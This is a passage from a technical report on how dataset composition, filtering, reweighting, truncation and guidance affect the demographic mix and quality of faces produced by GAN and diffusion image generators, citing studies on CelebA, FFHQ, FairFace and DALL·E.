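In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) applied the 2020 method to diffusion models and examined the weights it gave to training images. In one experiment on FFHQ, the skewed set was 80 percent women. If the skewed and balanced sets differed only in gender, each image of a woman should have a weight of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and each image of a man 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. But more than 75 percent of the skewed images received weights below 0.01, which effectively removed them from training even though they stayed in the dataset.

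The classifier was overconfident. With few reference images and many pixels in each, a network can learn to tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. Then c(x) is near zero for nearly every image in the skewed set, and the formula gives those images weights near zero. Such weights may also explain why reweighting scored so close to reference-only training in the GAN replication, although Um and Suh do not report their weights.

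Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by training the classifier on images with varying amounts of added noise, as diffusion training already does. Noise makes the two sets harder to tell apart, so the weights become less extreme and more of the skewed set contributes. In a simple two-dimensional test, this cut the total error in the estimated weights by about 61 percent. They also use the classifier to correct how the model learns to remove noise, moving it away from images typical of the skewed set.

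Most of the improvement came from this correction. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the model had an FID of 12.99 with no adjustment. The correction alone lowered it to 11.62, and combining it with the new weights lowered it to 11.51. The new weights alone did not help, giving an FID of 13.27.

### Diffusion models and the failure of reference-only training

The 2020 finding that training on a small balanced set produces no recognisable images does not hold for diffusion models on CelebA. Kim and colleagues used a reference dataset of 5 percent of CelebA, at most about 10,000 images, and did not add skew to the rest. They computed FID against the whole unbiased dataset and sorted the generated faces into four groups by gender and whether they had black hair. The last column adds the KL divergence of the four groups' shares from a uniform distribution.

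| Training method | FID | Women, not black hair | Men, not black hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | KL to uniform (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed data, equal weights | 3.55 | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.119 |
| Reference dataset alone | 2.82 | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.014 |
| 2020 reweighting | 2.43 | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.044 |
| Noise-dependent weights and correction | 2.40 | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.017 |

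Training on the reference dataset alone gave the most balanced output of the four methods, and a better FID than training on the skewed data. Some of that FID advantage comes from the better mix of faces, so it does not prove that the individual faces were as good. But the images were clearly usable, even though the experimenters had discarded roughly 95 percent of the available data. Reweighting gave an even better FID but left about a third of the original KL divergence.

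On FFHQ the order reversed. When the skewed set was 80 percent women and the reference dataset was 12.5 percent of its size, training on the reference dataset alone gave an FID of 6.22, while training on everything gave 4.88. Reducing the reference dataset to 1.25 percent, at most 875 images, worsened the scores to 12.69 and 7.29. FID was again measured against a balanced set, so training on everything scored better even though its mix was less balanced. The gap narrowed to 6.22 against 5.75 when the skewed set was 90 percent women and the reference dataset was the larger size.

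It isn't clear why the results differ between the two datasets. FFHQ was built for variety, so a small sample may miss more of it. The baselines also differed, because the equal-weights model's training data included the reference images for FFHQ but not for CelebA.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, both reference-only training and the 2020 reweighting still overfitted when the reference dataset was small (5 percent), and many of the generated pictures were identical. The results for diffusion models therefore support deletion only when enough varied images are left, and how many are enough depends on the dataset.

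### Variety within the smaller group

Choi and colleagues warn that reweighting can reduce variety within the minority group. This applies most strongly in the 90 percent setting, where the skewed set contains about 6,750 men and full reweighting makes each man count nine times as much as a woman. Training only on a small separate reference dataset discards all 6,750 men.

Vérine and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost any level of overall error, a model can produce every group in exactly the right proportion and still represent one group much worse than the others. In a simple example with two equal groups, the average error was 1, but the error was 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

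The theorem proves only that such models exist, and a real training method might never produce one. So the researchers also tested diffusion models trained on FFHQ, discarding generated images until the gender shares met the target. Precision and recall still differed clearly between women and men. The training data was only mildly skewed, at 56 percent women, and discarding generated images does not change the models. The gap therefore came from differences in how well the models had learned each group.

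## Changing the racial mix while holding dataset size fixed: the 2022 FairFace study

Replacing a large skewed set with a small balanced one changes both the mix of faces and the number of images, so a loss of quality could come from either. Maluleke and colleagues kept the number fixed and changed only the mix. They drew three overlapping training sets of 12,000 images each from FairFace, using only faces labelled Black or white, and trained a separate generator on each.

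| Training set | Black faces | White faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% Black | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| 50% Black | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 80% Black | 9,600 | 2,400 |

The generators were StyleGAN2-ADA models, a type of GAN adapted for small datasets, and produced 128 × 128 pixel images. Training used each photograph about 2,000 times, for a total of 25 million images.

None of these sets was made by deleting images from another. Balancing the 20 percent set by deletion would leave 2,400 faces of each race, or 4,800 images. The study's balanced set has 3,600 more Black faces than that, which deletion could not provide. The study can therefore show whether a balanced mix alone harms quality, but not what happens when a dataset shrinks. Experiments with diffusion models that vary the size of balanced datasets address that question.

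### The mix of generated faces

Maluleke and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 1,000 images from each model as Black, white, neither or impossible to tell. Three people answered each question, and hidden test questions screened out careless workers. The table counts only the images labelled Black or white, and includes a model trained on FFHQ. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

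| Training data | Black share in training | Black share in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |
| FairFace, 20% Black | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, 50% Black | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, 80% Black | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

All four outputs match their training data within the margin of error. This rules out large amplification, but a shift of two or three percentage points could go unnoticed.

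These figures leave out about a third of the images from the FairFace models. Annotators put roughly 18 percent under "neither" and couldn't tell the race in another 15 percent, although every training photograph had a Black or white label. Many of the unclear images were of poor quality. The researchers later ranked the images by quality, and annotators had been unable to tell the race in 41 percent of the bottom quarter, compared with 3 percent of the top quarter. If a model failed more often on one race, the figures would leave out those failures.

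### Image quality and the preference for white faces

The racial mix made almost no difference to FID, which was 5.60 for the model trained on 20 percent Black faces, 5.63 for the balanced one and 5.68 for the one trained on 80 percent. The researchers describe FID as a comparison with the training images, so a model's score should not worsen because it reproduces its own training mix. Balancing the mix doesn't seem to worsen FID when the number of images stays the same. If a model trained on a balanced, pruned dataset gets a worse FID, the missing images are a more likely cause than the new mix.

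Human judges did see a difference between the models, slightly preferring the one trained on more white faces in every pairing. They made 54,000 comparisons, half of them between images from different models. In each comparison, they saw two generated images and picked the one more likely to be fake, and the other counted as preferred.

That might reflect the annotators or the photographs. Maluleke and colleagues tested this with 1,700 comparisons between real photographs of Black and white people. Annotators preferred the white person's photograph 55.2 percent of the time, plus or minus 2.3 points. The photographs of white people might have been technically better, or the annotators might have been better at judging faces of their own race. The researchers had not recorded the annotators' race, so they could not check.

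This preference is large enough to account for the differences between the models. Suppose annotators favour the white face in 55.2 percent of mixed pairs and have no preference between two faces of the same race. A model's expected score against another is then 50 percent plus 5.2 points times the difference between the share of its faces that are white and the other model's share.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Expected from the real-photo preference alone |
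| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% Black against 80% Black | 53.9% ± 1.0 | 53.1% |
| 20% Black against 50% Black | 52.0% ± 1.0 | 51.6% |
| 50% Black against 80% Black | 51.0% ± 1.0 | 51.6% |

All three expected values fall within the margins. The calculation is rough because it ignores the images that annotators labelled as neither race, but the overall preference rates give little reason to think that any of the three models generates better faces than the others.

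A simpler test, in which annotators labelled single images as real or fake, also showed no clear effect. Among the images they judged real, the ratio of Black to white faces was 0.26, 1.1 and 3.8 for the three models, close to the training ratios of 0.25, 1 and 4.

### Does a group's share affect how well a model draws it?

The other 27,000 comparisons were between images from the same model. Calculated from the published counts, the rate at which annotators preferred a white face to a Black one was 60.4 percent for the model trained on 20 percent Black faces, 59.5 percent for the balanced model and 54.7 percent for the model trained on 80 percent Black faces. The rate for real photographs was 55.2 percent, close to that of the third model, so the other two seem to widen the gap. But the rate would fall whether Black faces improved or white faces got worse, so we can't tell from it which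 happened.

To compare faces across models, Maluleke and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to combine all the comparisons into a single ranking of 3,000 images. It gives each image a score s and sets the probability that image i beats image j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). They then counted how many of the highest-ranked faces of each race came from each model, adjusting for how many faces of that race the model should produce. In the table, equal values of about 0.33 would mean the training mix made no difference.

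| Best images of each race | White: from 20% white set | From 50% | From 80% | Black: from 20% Black set | From 50% | From 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Top 25 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Top 50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Top 100 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Top 500 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

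The best faces of each race tend to come from the model trained on the most faces of that race. This effect almost disappears by the top 500, which is about half of all the faces of each race. The top rows are also based on few images. Eight of the ten best white faces came from the model trained on 80 percent white faces, but about five would have if the mix had no effect.

The paper gives only weak evidence that images of Black faces improve as their share of the training data grows, and it is inconsistent on this point. The introduction says that their quality stays constant whatever their share, while the results section says that quality rises with share for both races. The table supports the results section, but only for the highest-ranked images. Over the whole ranking, the researchers report that images of white faces were better when white faces were the majority, but they make no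 such claim for Black faces, which may explain the introduction's statement.

Even if the effect is real, pruning may not produce it, because deleting white faces raises the Black share of the dataset without adding any Black faces. In this study, a group's share and its number of photographs rose together, so the model that generated the best Black faces had trained on 9,600 photographs of Black people instead of 2,400.

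### Other evidence on quality by race

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged single faces as real or generated. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, trained on the mostly white FFHQ. Participants judged 69.5 percent of the generated white faces to be real, but only 50.5 percent of the generated non-white ones. For real photographs the figures were 52.2 and 51.3 percent, so a general tendency to judge white faces as real can't explain the gap. The result fits the idea that a generator produces more convincing faces for the majority group in its training data, though the experiment did not vary the training mix.

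The pattern may not hold for newer generators. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used a racially mixed set of faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Their participants told real faces from generated ones at better than chance.

The discriminator could also contribute to a quality gap in GANs, because the generator learns from its scores. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, scored the FFHQ photographs with StyleGAN3's discriminator, which has the same design as StyleGAN2's. Images that were brighter or showed lighter skin got higher scores. Human raters labelled none of the 100 top-scoring faces as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Very bright images were not especially common in the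 training data, so frequency alone does not explain the scores. If the training method favours light skin, balancing the data would not fully remove the gap. But the score estimates whether an image is real or generated, not how good it looks, and Grissom and colleagues did not measure the effect on generated faces.

### Truncation

A trained generator's output also depends on how people draw images from it. StyleGAN turns random numbers into an intermediate list of numbers, w, and builds the face from that. The average of all these lists, w̄, produces a kind of average face. Truncation moves every w towards that average, and *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the formula:

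w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ at 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, every face is half as far from the average, and at 0 the model produces the same face every time. Faces near the average resemble more of the training data, so the model generates them better, but unusual faces become rarer as ψ falls.

Truncation at a ψ of 0.5 cut the share of faces perceived as Black from 4 percent to zero in the model trained on FFHQ. Maluleke and colleagues then generated 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels and labelled them with an automatic classifier. The classifier's labels matched FairFace's own 84 percent of the time. On a sample of real photographs, it hardly ever confused Black and white faces, but it labelled as "neither" about half of the faces that annotators called white. Its trends are therefore more reliable than its exact shares. Truncation increased the share of whichever race was the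 majority, so the model trained on 80 percent Black faces produced an even larger share of Black faces.

A simple model shows why small groups disappear so quickly. Suppose position along one direction in the space of w determines which of two groups a face appears to belong to, and these positions follow a bell curve centred on w̄. A group that makes up 4 percent of the output then lies more than 1.75 standard deviations to one side of w̄. At a ψ of 0.5, a face has to start more than 3.5 standard deviations out to stay in that group, which happens about once in 4,300 images.

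| Smaller group's share without truncation | At ψ = 0.75 | At ψ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 33% | 28% | 19% |
| 45% | 43% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this calculation, a model with an even split keeps that split under truncation, and Maluleke and colleagues likewise conclude that a well-balanced training set can reduce the problem. But truncation would increase a small remaining imbalance, and at a ψ of 0 even a balanced model produces a single face. Truncation can also change attributes that nobody balanced. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that it makes skin lighter, facial hair rarer, lighting flatter and poses more frontal.

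People use truncation because the pictures look better. Annotators preferred images made at a ψ of 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7 percent of the time. But in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023), FID worsened from about 37 to about 81 at the same setting, because FID also measures variety, which truncation reduces. For *Capturing variability in children's faces*, researchers generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces at a ψ of 0.75. They then picked out children's faces by hand until they had 80 to 100 in each of five racial categories, partly to counter the model's excess of white faces.

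### Guidance in diffusion models

Maluleke and colleagues asked whether guidance, a common setting in diffusion models, has the same effect. Guidance pushes each step of generation towards images that fit a prompt or label y more closely. In principle, it multiplies the probability of an image x by p(y|x)^w, where p(y|x) measures how well the image fits y and w is the guidance scale. If a typical image of a woman fits the label "blond" at 0.9 and a typical image of a man at 0.6, guidance multiplies the ratio of women to men by 1.5 at a scale of 1 and by 7.6 at a scale of 5.

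Later experiments found a similar drift. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a model on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. Without retraining the model, they found that low guidance could make its output less stereotyped than the training data, while high guidance made it more stereotyped. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, varied guidance in a model trained on CelebA. The share of women moved by 20.6 percentage points when they asked for smiling faces and by 39.2 points for blond hair.

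They also tested a text-to-image model that two methods from other researchers had already made more balanced. Across guidance scales, the share of women in its pictures of 33 occupations still changed by an average of 13.2 points with one method and 19.3 with the other. Those methods change the model instead of its training data, so this does not directly test balanced datasets. Guidance needs a prompt or label, so a face generator that takes neither avoids this kind of drift. For any other diffusion model, a balance score measured at one guidance scale may not hold at the scale a user chooses.

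## Filtering out sexual and violent images: the effect on gender balance in DALL·E 2

Maluleke and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of faces in their training sets. Companies that build large image generators also delete training images, but usually because the images are sexual, violent, badly captioned or nearly identical to others. These deletions can still change the mix of people, because the deleted images don't show every group equally often.

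OpenAI released the text-to-image model DALL·E 2 in 2022, after training it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data and found that this sometimes increased the proportion of men in generated images.

### What the filters removed

OpenAI trained image classifiers to find sexual and violent content. It set them to catch nearly every objectionable image, even if they also caught many harmless ones, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters deleted about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break the company's content policy.

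To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI gives no counts for this comparison and doesn't report the same test for DALL·E 2.

Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The filters did not necessarily delete 14 percent of the images of women, because many captions of pictures of people contain neither word.

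By those figures, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by 8.5 percent. If a generator drew 30 percent women for some prompt, a change of that size would lower the figure to about 28 percent, far too little to explain an almost all-male set of CEOs. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the women in business settings, and guidance may also have enlarged a small difference. OpenAI did not break down its keyword counts by occupation, so we can't tell.

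### Why they removed more women than men

OpenAI suggests two causes. Even if women and men appear equally often in the data, more of the images of women may be sexualised, in which case an accurate filter would remove more images of women than of men. The classifiers may also wrongly flag ordinary pictures of women. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found this kind of error in three classifiers that other researchers had used to filter datasets or generated images. They ran each classifier on photographs from two captioned-image collections, treated all the photographs as safe, and counted every "not safe for work" (NSFW) flag as a mistake.

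| Classifier | Google Conceptual Captions: women / men flagged | MSCOCO: women / men flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% / 0.7% | 5.1% / 0.8% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% / 4.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% |

Filtering the Conceptual Captions sample with the first classifier would lower the share of images showing women from 36.4 to 31.9 percent. Many of the flagged women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. The classifier relied mainly on faces, and in one picture it focused on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. A few of the flagged images had a more sexual tone, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

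The same classifier flagged 12.3 percent of the images of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5 percent of those aged 30 to 64 and none of those aged 65 or over. It also flagged 8.4 percent of the images of lighter-skinned people and 1.9 percent of those of darker-skinned people, although Leu and colleagues had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people and urge caution about that result. A filter like this could therefore change the age and skin-tone mix as well.

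OpenAI trained its own classifiers, so these numbers do not measure the bias of the classifiers it used. But the large differences between the three classifiers suggest that the choice of classifier matters a lot. CLIP-distance had almost no gender gap on MSCOCO.

### Restoring the original mix

OpenAI kept the filters and reweighted the remaining images to correct the mix, using a method similar to the one Choi and colleagues applied to CelebA. It derived the weights from a second classifier, trained to tell the unfiltered dataset from the filtered one.

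The company illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cat images and half dog images. If filters delete 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, two cat images remain for every dog image. Doubling the weight of each dog image restores the original proportions, which are even only because the dataset was even before filtering.

Suppose instead that the original data had 60 men for every 40 women, and that filtering removed 6 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women. That would leave 56.4 men and 34.4 women. Counting each woman 1.09 times as much as each man would restore the 60/40 split, while an equal split would require a factor of 1.64. OpenAI aims for the smaller correction and says that fixing bias in the original dataset was beyond the scope of this work. Even a perfect correction would therefore leave a model that draws more men than women for "a ceo".

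The second classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would learn the filters' rule and give all the remaining images the same weight, because every one of them appears in both datasets. Equal weights would correct nothing. OpenAI avoided this by training a very simple classifier on features from a small version of CLIP. It could detect broad categories that the filters had thinned out, such as pictures of women, without predicting which individual images they would remove.

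When OpenAI retrained the filtered GLIDE model briefly with the new weights, its output for the biased prompts became much closer to the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1 percent of their original values. This is encouraging because the weights came from the images alone. But reweighting can't bring back deleted images, so any variety the filters removed from the images of women is still missing.

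### Narrower filters in DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for this next model, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images so that they removed fewer pictures. It also added narrower filters for particular problems, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the card, OpenAI loosened the broad filters because this made the training set larger and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Images of women had been over-represented among those removed as sexual.

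OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures for the change. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's images tended to be white, young and female, as the company says they did in DALL·E 2's. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more diverse people, and left the training data as it was.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) later reported the opposite gender skew in the same model. For prompts about individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 86 percent of the people DALL·E 3 produced were men. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since users in the early trial chose their own. So the female skew in that trial is not good evidence that the new filters solved the problem.

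### The effect on image quality

Removing a small share of unsafe images seems to reduce image quality very little. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on datasets that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. A classifier flagged 96,000 of the full dataset's 7.94 million images (1.2 percent) as unsafe. Deleting them reduced unsafe output from 20.6 to 16.6 percent on a set of mostly adversarial prompts. It did not measurably worsen FID, how well pictures matched their prompts, or ImageReward, a score that predicts which images people prefer.

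Those results come from removing a very small share of the training images, which were AI-generated. None of the three scores measures the demographic mix, so they could stay the same even if women became rarer in the images.

ImageReward may favour some groups. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested scoring models on sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. ImageReward and another preference model, HPS, generally ranked images of white people highest. Developers use such models to choose training images and to tune and evaluate generators.

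The researchers also adjusted the random noise that a generator starts from to raise each score. After they did this with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the images of Black people as white. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the images labelled female changed to male. Selecting existing photographs by score would shift a dataset in the same direction, though probably less strongly than optimising new images does.

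### Filters that select better images

Quality filters usually delete far more data than safety filters do. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a quality filter that uses CLIP to score how well each web image matches its caption. The filter kept the best-matching 30 percent of 12.8 million image-caption pairs (a pruning fraction of 0.7), the same share as in DataComp, a benchmark for building datasets.

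Researchers labelled perceived gender with commercial face-analysis software, using about 11,000 images that each showed one face. Before sexual and violent images were filtered out, there were 42.1 percent more images of men than of women. Afterwards there were 63.9 percent more, and the share of women had fallen from about 41 to 38 percent. A second labelling method showed a similar drop, from about 44 to 42 percent. The filter was more likely to remove older women than older men, and younger men than younger women. It was also more likely to remove images whose captions contained LGBTQ+ terms.

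Hong and colleagues note that the filter's results may depend on something other than the people in the images. For example, images of some groups may come from websites with better captions. The effect on the dataset is the same either way, but the remedy would be different.

A filter for visual appeal had the opposite effect on gender. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The study compared captions of images scoring above and below 6.5, a common threshold that only about 625,000 of 1.2 billion images reached. Among the high-scoring images, captions mentioning women were more common than expected, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 of the high-scoring captions,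 and "non-binary" in none.

A developer who used both filters might therefore end up with more or fewer images of women, depending on the thresholds. Images with captions mentioning LGBTQ+ people would become rarer in either case. Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor reproduces the "male gaze" of western art, so extra images of women don't guarantee a better portrayal.

### Removing near-duplicates

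Deleting near-identical images seems the least likely kind of pruning to affect demographics, because it leaves one image from each group of copies. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 to stop the model from reproducing its training images. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the safety filters. Human judges slightly preferred images from a model trained on the reduced dataset, so removing redundant images may improve quality. OpenAI reports no keyword counts for this step, so its effect on the mix of people is unknown.

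Slyman, Lee and colleagues (*FairDeDup*, 2024) looked for such an effect in CLIP models, which match images with text but don't generate images. They trained one model on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and another on half of it. They chose that half with SemDeDup, a method that groups images by visual similarity and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates within a group.

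Overall accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, a standard test, the model's top five guesses included the correct label 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for the full dataset. Slyman and colleagues then asked the models to sort photographs of people into 52 categories, such as occupations, and compared how often they were correct for each demographic group. A gap of 0.1 in the table means a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups.

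| Gap in recognition | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, worst category | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, worst category | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

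SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, slightly narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects on skin tone. In an image-search test, it also increased gender skew in the results, with mixed effects for race and age. Many of these changes are small enough that a second training run might alter them.

FairDeDup, the researchers' own method, changes which image it keeps from each set of near-duplicates. The user lists groups to protect, and the method keeps the image that best matches whichever group is least represented among the images already kept. Compared with SemDeDup, it reduced the gender and skin-tone gaps but widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

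To measure directly how deduplication changes a dataset, they also applied both methods to a smaller collection with demographic labels. People not labelled masculine made up 32.9 percent of the collection before deduplication, 31.9 percent after SemDeDup and 32.3 percent after FairDeDup. If a generator's output changed by the same amount, it would shift by only about one percentage point. The change could be larger on web data, where some groups may appear in many more duplicate images than others.

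### What developers have disclosed since

Developers now publish little about their training images. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI named the LAION datasets used to train its early Stable Diffusion models, but described the data for a 2024 version only as varied, "including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

OpenAI gave more detail about outputs when it released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It compared the new system with DALL·E 3, using prompts that did not specify gender or race.

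| Share of people generated | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men, prompts for individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| White, prompts for individuals | 90% | 67% |
| White, prompts for groups | 81% | 64% |
| Light skin, prompts for individuals | 90% | 59% |
| Light skin, prompts for groups | 88% | 62% |

The output for each prompt was more uniform than these totals suggest. OpenAI ran every prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o produced both men and women for only 46 percent of the prompts about individuals. For the rest, it drew the same gender every time. If each prompt had matched the overall 79/21 split, nearly all of them would have produced at least one woman and one man.

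The company planned to reduce the remaining skew by adding more diverse examples in post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists the broad sources of the newer models' data, including the public internet, partner companies and users. It also mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce risks.

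## Diffusion models trained on balanced face datasets of different sizes

Balancing a dataset by deleting images makes it smaller, which could itself change who appears in the generated images. When researchers trained GANs on 12,000 FairFace images each, the racial mix of the output closely matched that of the training data. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) tested whether diffusion models also reproduce their training mix, including when they are trained on balanced datasets with as few as 300 images.

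They used FFHQ and the 28,760 FairFace photographs labelled Black or white. They trained a diffusion model on each full dataset, then trained diffusion models and GANs on balanced subsets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. They balanced each subset for a single attribute: gender, race (FairFace only) or age in seven bands (FFHQ only). The diffusion model was a light version of ADM, a common design, and the GAN was StyleGAN2-ADA, which the earlier FairFace experiment also used.

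### Drift from the training mix

On the full datasets, every majority grew.

| Training data | Group | Share in training | Share in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ | Women | 55.3% | 58% |
| FairFace, Black and white faces | White | 57.5% | 66% |
| FairFace, Black and white faces | Men | 51.4% | 54% |

Perera and Patel also report that, for FFHQ, faces over 50 were rarer in the generated images than in the training photographs. But they print identical age shares for both, so the size of the difference is unknown.

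Classifier error alone probably doesn't explain the racial shift. The race classifier was right on 97 percent of real photographs. If every mistake had turned a Black face into a white one, the white share would be about 3 points too high, but the measured rise was 8.5 points. However, the classifier may have been less accurate on generated faces, especially badly drawn ones.

For the balanced subsets, they show the output shares only as charts and describe them in words.

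| Balanced attribute | Diffusion output | GAN output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, FFHQ | Mostly women at 300 and 10,000 images, more men at 1,000, near balance at 700 and 5,000 | More men at 300 and 700, near balance with larger sets |
| Gender, FairFace | More women, increasingly so as the set grows | More women at 300 and 700, near balance with larger sets |
| Race, FairFace | More white faces, most extremely at 5,000 and 10,000 | Near balance at every size |
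| Age, FFHQ | No consistent pattern | Mostly near balance, with too few people aged 11–20 or over 60 |

Training these diffusion models on balanced datasets did not reliably produce balanced output. Adding images did not fix the imbalance, which showed no simple trend with dataset size. On FairFace, models trained on gender-balanced subsets produced too many women, and the excess grew with subset size up to 10,000 images, but the model trained on all 28,760 images produced too many men.

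Some of this may be variation between training runs. Perera and Patel generated five batches of images from their models and averaged the shares, which reduces the chance error in sampling images. At 10,000 images per batch, that error is under half a percentage point. But they don't report training the same model twice, so we can't tell how much the output would change between training runs.

They suggest that copying is part of the cause for the smallest sets. Diffusion models trained on few images often reproduced their training photographs, some much more often than others. If half the output copied 20 of the 300 photographs, the overall gender split would typically move by about 6 points, because the split among 20 randomly chosen photographs typically differs from 50/50 by about 11 points. This explanation is much weaker for the sets of 5,000 and 10,000, where copying was less common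 and the racial drift was worst.

### Image quality by race and age

Perera and Patel computed FID for each group separately, comparing generated images with training images. These are the scores for the race-balanced sets.

| Training images | Diffusion: white | Diffusion: Black | GAN: white | GAN: Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 62.86 | 70.54 | 112.81 | 121.99 |
| 700 | 68.26 | 80.20 | 79.66 | 79.31 |
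| 1,000 | 60.05 | 68.38 | 69.14 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 90.91 | 105.87 | 28.31 | 25.69 |
| 10,000 | 96.63 | 88.72 | 18.04 | 17.02 |

The GAN improved steadily with more data and drew the two groups about equally well when trained on 700 or more images. The diffusion model scored better on white faces at every size except 10,000. Its scores were worse at 10,000 images than at 300. Copying partly explains this decline, because a model that reproduces its training photographs gets a good FID against them.

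The paper doesn't explain why the diffusion model trained on 10,000 race-balanced images did so badly. The same design trained on 10,000 gender-balanced images, also from FairFace, scored 48.07 for men and 49.11 for women, about half the race-balanced model's scores. Since the training sets are so similar, something probably went wrong in training the race-balanced model or generating images from it. If so, that model, which is also one of the two with an "extreme" excess of white faces, is a poor guide to how diffusion models in general treat a balanced set.

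The age-balanced sets show the same contrast. Each cell gives the diffusion model's FID, then the GAN's.

| Age | 300 images | 700 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 107 / 185 | 112 / 137 | 122 / 120 | 186 / 59 | 142 / 40 |
| 11–20 | 109 / 173 | 111 / 128 | 125 / 124 | 165 / 62 | 148 / 44 |
| 21–30 | 92 / 180 | 102 / 122 | 134 / 112 | 137 / 52 | 119 / 37 |
| 31–40 | 92 / 149 | 105 / 116 | 133 / 108 | 133 / 54 | 131 / 37 |
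| 41–50 | 97 / 144 | 109 / 114 | 116 / 103 | 138 / 48 | 125 / 33 |
| 51–60 | 77 / 140 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 92 | 145 / 45 | 123 / 30 |
| Over 60 | 63 / 165 | 101 / 129 | 108 / 102 | 146 / 48 | 134 / 35 |

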